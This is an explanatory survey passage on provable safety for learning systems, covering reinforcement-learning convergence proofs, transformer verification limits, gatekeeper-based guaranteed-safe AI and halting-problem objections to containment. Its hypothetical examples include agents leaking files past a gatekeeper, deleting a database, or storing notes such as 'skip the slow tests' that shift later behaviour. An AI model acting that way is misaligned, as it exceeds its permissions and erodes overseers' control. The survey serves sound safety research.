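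John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that temporal-difference learning with linear estimates converges almost surely when the data come from the policy being evaluated. Off-policy learning can also converge if each state has its own entry in a table, because raising one estimate doesn't automatically raise another. Learning can diverge when it combines off-policy data, shared weights, and estimates based on other estimates.

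Researchers have designed variants that converge off-policy for linear estimates, including gradient and emphatic temporal-difference methods. Zhang also cites a 2025 result on Q-learning, a method for finding the best actions. The result shows that Q-learning approaches a bounded region instead of diverging when its estimates are linear and its behaviour changes as it learns. This guarantee is weaker than convergence to one answer, and it doesn't cover multi-layer networks.

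### Convergence proofs checked by computer

Published convergence proofs sometimes contain errors. Zhang lists a peer-reviewed paper on off-policy learning whose erratum withdrew a major result, and a standard textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. Such errors make the field a good candidate for proof assistants.

Early formal work concentrated on Aryeh Dvoretzky's 1950s theorem, which gives general conditions for stochastic approximation to converge. In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022), Vajjha and colleagues used Coq, now called Rocq, to prove the theorem for quantities that are single real numbers. They also proved an extended version in which the quantities that control each step may be random. Mark Chevallier formalised the theorem in Isabelle in 2024.

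The Robbins–Siegmund theorem implies a more general version of Dvoretzky's theorem. Both theorems describe only limiting behavior, so they don't establish how many samples are enough. *An abstract effective convergence theorem for stochastic processes* (2025) gives quantitative versions of both but does not formalize them in a proof assistant.

Zhang produced the first formal proofs, in Lean, that Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning converge almost surely when each sample depends on the one before. Chevallier had suggested that a proof for Q-learning was close once Dvoretzky's theorem was in place. Zhang disagrees, because the usual form of Q-learning also requires a proof that the step sizes for every state-action pair almost surely sum to infinity.

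Zhang's proof uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem because Lean's mathematical library contained too little about differential equations for the other method. For temporal-difference learning, V is half the squared distance between the weights and their limit. Q-learning needs a different V because its average update is only known to shrink the largest error in the table. The largest error is not a smooth function, so the proof uses a smooth approximation to it. The proof groups the updates into blocks to deal with dependent samples.

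The project took three months of part-time work, and Zhang, who had never used Lean, relied on language models for help. About a tenth of the code, or 1,000 lines, proves one formula for an expected value that most papers would treat as obvious. Zhang judged in November 2025 that language models could not have completed the project alone. AI agents have since formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, so that judgement is probably out of date.

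The theorems cover problems with finitely many states and actions, data from a fixed policy, and step sizes of 1/(t+2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang expects convergence rates and gradient temporal-difference methods to be fairly easy to add. Methods whose behaviour changes as they learn, such as training a network while it controls an aircraft, would need major changes to the framework, because each update to the weights alters the probabilities of later data.

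## What do these limits mean for language models and AI agents?

Most language models are transformers, which lack the hidden state of a recurrent network, and their weights usually stay fixed in use. However, the text they generate serves as memory. At each step, the model takes in all the tokens (words or parts of words) so far, generates the next one and adds it to the text.

### The text is the state

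A language model's state is therefore the text so far, including its instructions, the user's messages and its own output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that real models limit this text to a large fixed length, the context window, such as 256,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1,280,000 possible texts that fill the window, compared with about 10^616 states for the 128-unit recurrent network.

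An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running programs or sending messages. Its state includes the files it can change, the tools and websites it uses, and any notes it has stored. A proof about its next action has to cover everything these might contain or return.

Stored notes also let an agent's behaviour change while its weights stay the same. For example, an agent that writes "skip the slow tests" in a file it reads before every task may behave differently on later tasks. Freezing the weights is the simplest remedy for a flight controller that learns, but it doesn't prevent these changes in an agent.

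Some systems have the model summarize the text when it gets long and continue from the summary alone. An instruction such as "never email customers" then stays in the model's input only if every summary repeats it. To prove that the agent always obeys the instruction, someone would first have to prove that every summary includes it.

### One pass and many

Each layer of a transformer updates a vector of numbers for every token, mainly by attention, which scores how relevant the other tokens are and takes a weighted average of their vectors. The usual weighting, softmax, gives a token with score s a weight proportional to e^s. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass always finishes.

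*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites earlier work showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is probably outside this class. If so, any transformer that answers immediately will get some long series wrong.

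The task becomes easy if the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, because each pass then applies only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by generating t tokens. Each token records the machine's new control state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The model reads the current cell by using attention to find the machine's last visit to that cell. The generated text serves as the tape, so without a limit on its length, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the model will eventually write a given word.

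That proof uses hard attention, which ignores every token except those with the highest score. Softmax always gives the other tokens some weight. If one token scores 3 and a thousand others score 0, the first gets only 2% of the weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating a machine that has counters instead of a tape. A counter's value is the number of "add one" tokens minus the number of "subtract one" tokens, and averaging is enough to compare the two. To handle arbitrary inputs, the model also needs information about how far apart tokens are.

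Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, compare what such constructions require to simulate t steps of a machine that uses s tape cells:

| Construction | Attention | Depth and width | Bits per number | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | fixed | grow as log t | proportional to t |
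| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | fixed | grow as t | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | grow as log t | grow as log log t | proportional to t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | softmax | grow as log s | grow as log log s | proportional to t |

The construction by Brösamle and Eckstein is the closest to real models, which have many layers and low precision. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is enough for contexts up to about 10^38 tokens. But each of their networks works only up to a limit chosen in advance, so no single network can simulate a machine indefinitely.

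These results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a search algorithm. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept the whole text failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models handled long texts better, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made almost no difference.

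A language model that must stop when its context window is full always halts. If any random choices are fixed, anyone can find out what it does with one prompt by running it. It is harder to verify what the model does with every prompt, or to verify agents that can use files to continue their work after the window is full.

### Can a transformer ever give a forbidden answer?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text once and accept or reject it. It examines whether a given transformer accepts any text at all, which is a basic safety question if acceptance stands for a forbidden answer.

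The undecidability proof uses a tiling puzzle, which consists of a set of tiles and rules about which may be neighbours. The transformer reads a text that lists the tiles of a triangle row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. For example, the fifth tile is the second in row three, and the tile below it is the eighth. The transformer computes each tile's row and column, uses attention to find its neighbours, and accepts the text if every neighbouring pair obeys the rules. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles and rules whether a valid triangle of any size exists, so no algorithm can decide for every transformer whether it accepts any text.

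The proof needs hard attention and detailed information about each token's position. It still works if the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the text's length. It does not settle whether softmax would make the question easier.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that two attention layers are enough for undecidability, even if the model has no information about the order of the tokens. Their proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists.

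Two rounds of averaging can check a solution to such an equation. Take x² = 2y² + 1, and let a text contain x copies of the letter *a*, y copies of *b* and one end marker. When all scores are equal, softmax gives a plain average, so the first layer can calculate each symbol's share of the text. For x = 3 and y = 2, the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. To square the share of *a*, every position holding an *a* supplies the value 1/2, every other position supplies 0, and the second layer averages them to get 1/4. The equation holds because

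(1/2)² = 2 × (1/3)² + (1/6)²

A transformer that makes this check accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution.

Restrictions can make the question decidable, much as Alsmann and Lange found for state space models:

| Restriction on the transformer | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|
| Hard attention, detailed positions, any length | undecidable |
| Softmax, two attention layers, no positions, any length | undecidable |
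| Hard attention, detailed positions, length limit written as a tally | NP-complete |
| Hard attention, detailed positions, length limit written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | in NEXP |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | decidable, NEXP-hard |

Attention computed with a fixed number of bits can't distinguish all long texts, so a very long accepted text can be shortened and still be accepted, as with state space models. If the position codes repeat, removing a whole number of cycles leaves the codes of the later tokens unchanged. The length of the shortest accepted text is then at most exponential in the model's size.

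Length limits help in theory, but even small models remain hard to verify in the worst case. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), certifying that a model never gives a particular output is co-NP-complete for two attention layers with one head each. A single prompt that produces the output is enough to prove a leak, but a proof that no such prompt exists may have to be extremely long. Comparing models can be even harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that for one kind of hard attention, deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete. The proof uses transformers that encode very large counters, so the paper suggests looking for types of transformer that can't do this.

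### What verifiers can handle

Practical tools check much narrower properties. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) checks whether a transformer that classifies reviews as positive or negative gives the same answer when one word's vector changes slightly. A large enough range of changes can include the vectors of the word's synonyms.

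Attention makes bounds harder to calculate because it multiplies two uncertain numbers. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product never exceeds either number, so either can serve as a linear upper bound. When q is 1 and k is 0, k gives the exact answer, 0, while q gives 1. When q is smaller than k, q is the better bound. An earlier tool always used the same bound, but Liu and colleagues use a mixture, (1 − α)q + αk, and adjust α for each product by gradient descent.

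The tests covered 1,400 cases on models with one to six layers and 512 hidden units, and on the four-layer TinyBERT. On six-layer models, the new method could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier tool could. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers of width 12,288. Each test also involved only one classification, whereas an agent generates thousands of tokens and acts on them. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

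Even if verifiers could handle larger models, researchers would still have to decide what to verify. Bollig's list of problems for future research includes what a useful specification for a transformer could be. It is easy to define what it means for a model to keep the same label when a word changes, but hard to define "gives no dangerous advice".

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

Some researchers want to prove AI systems safe without analysing every weight. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with at least human-level general ability. In their plan, powerful AI would write programs and proofs that those programs meet human requirements. People would have to trust only a small proof checker, and hardware could block any program without a valid proof.

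In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues divided the task into three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier doesn't have to examine the AI's network if a small gatekeeper checks every action before it happens.

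Suppose an agent manages a company's files, and a gatekeeper allows it to delete or change a file only if another intact copy exists. Then "every original file has at least one intact copy" is an inductive invariant, provided that disks don't fail and nothing else can alter the files. The proof holds for any prompts, stored notes and weights. But the agent could still send all the files to a competitor, because the invariant doesn't cover secrecy.

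Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that gaps like these are the main obstacle. A proof concerns symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate and its input measurements are correct. One proposed use of guaranteed safety is to certify that a DNA sequence can't harm people. Dickson objects that this would require a model of the sequence's effects on the human body that is detailed enough to support a proof, and biology is nowhere near having one.

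Supporters can reply that a world model need not be complete if it is cautious. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could make only sequences from an approved list, and proving that it does so would not require simulating the body. But the proof would show only that the machine follows the list. Someone would still have to use ordinary scientific evidence to decide what belongs on it, and a short list would rule out most new medicines.

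In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme in this area led by Dalrymple. By 2026 AI could write very long formal proofs, which made that part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan look realistic. World models had advanced less. Even Teuber and colleagues' proofs about aircraft avoidance, where a near-collision is easy to define, do not hold if the other aircraft climbs or descends.

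Dickson offered an argument but no rival system, so there is no competing result to compare. The evidence supports the objection for open-ended harm in the physical world. The objection is weaker for agents that work inside a computer, where the gatekeeper can inspect files and permissions directly and software defines what most actions do. Even there, the gatekeeper does not protect anything the specification leaves out.

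### Does the halting problem rule out safe AI?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues raised another objection in 2021, which would apply even if people could define harm perfectly. They argued that no algorithm can reliably contain a superintelligent AI, because the algorithm would have to solve the halting problem.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it would ever harm people. For any harmless program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then causes harm. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could detect harm in every program could also decide whether P stops. No algorithm can do that for every harmless program.

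The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must classify every possible program. A gatekeeper can instead reject any program that lacks a valid safety proof. It would reject some harmless programs, as any sound gatekeeper must, but this makes it less useful, not less safe. Engineers already work this way when they design a flight controller whose safety they can show, rather than trying to decide whether an arbitrary program is a safe one. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach either, because it covers the class of all programs and not a smaller class that designers choose.

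Gabriel Melo and colleagues made a version of this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, that is, whether its outputs meet a given standard. They propose building AI from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and designing it so it always halts.

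A limit on the number of tokens easily guarantees halting, but an agent can still delete a database with its first few tokens. A limit on each run also doesn't limit what an agent can do across runs if it leaves notes for the next one. For a fixed model with a finite set of inputs, guaranteed halting makes verification decidable, since a program could try every input, but trying all 10^1,280,000 possible texts is impractical.

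Building an agent from safe operations is more promising, but safe operations can be unsafe in combination. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to send an email, yet sending the email after reading the file can leak its contents. The proof again needs an inductive invariant, a property that every operation preserves whatever came before, such as "no confidential data has reached a process that can send email". Melo and colleagues' approach works where designers can find such an invariant, but their theorem doesn't provide one.

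### Would a Lyapunov function help?

Lyapunov functions avoid a search through states, which could help with a system that has 10^1,280,000 of them. For a pendulum, the function measures something like the distance from upright. Language models have no accepted counterpart, because nobody has defined a number that is zero for safe behaviour and grows as the behaviour gets less safe.

Developers could train another network to score how dangerous a text is and use the score as V. They would then have to prove that V never rises too far, for every text and every reply from a tool, which means verifying two large networks instead of one. Even with such a proof, if the scorer rated a harmful text as safe, V could fall steadily while the agent did damage.

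Simple quantities can be used to prove simple properties. If an agent may take at most 100 actions, the number remaining falls by one with each action, which proves that the agent eventually stops. If a gatekeeper blocks any purchase that would take total spending above £1,000, the invariant is that total spending never exceeds £1,000. Neither quantity measures whether the actions or purchases are good.

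Contraction is a poor fit for agents because it makes the effects of early inputs fade. An agent told at the start not to touch the payroll system should still obey that instruction 10,000 steps later.

Convergence theorems don't show that a multi-layer network has learned its task well, and a network that has learned it well may still be unsafe. Training error measures only how well the model predicts text or earns rewards in training, so a model with low error can still behave dangerously on a prompt unlike anything in its training data.

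Supermartingale certificates can bound the chance of failure, but they require a model of the environment's randomness. An engineer can measure gusts of wind and put a limit on them, but a person trying to misuse an agent will look for the rare prompt that works and can then send it every time. A bound that assumes random prompts does not protect against this. A proof would have to hold for the worst prompt, which again requires checking every text or finding an invariant that covers them all.
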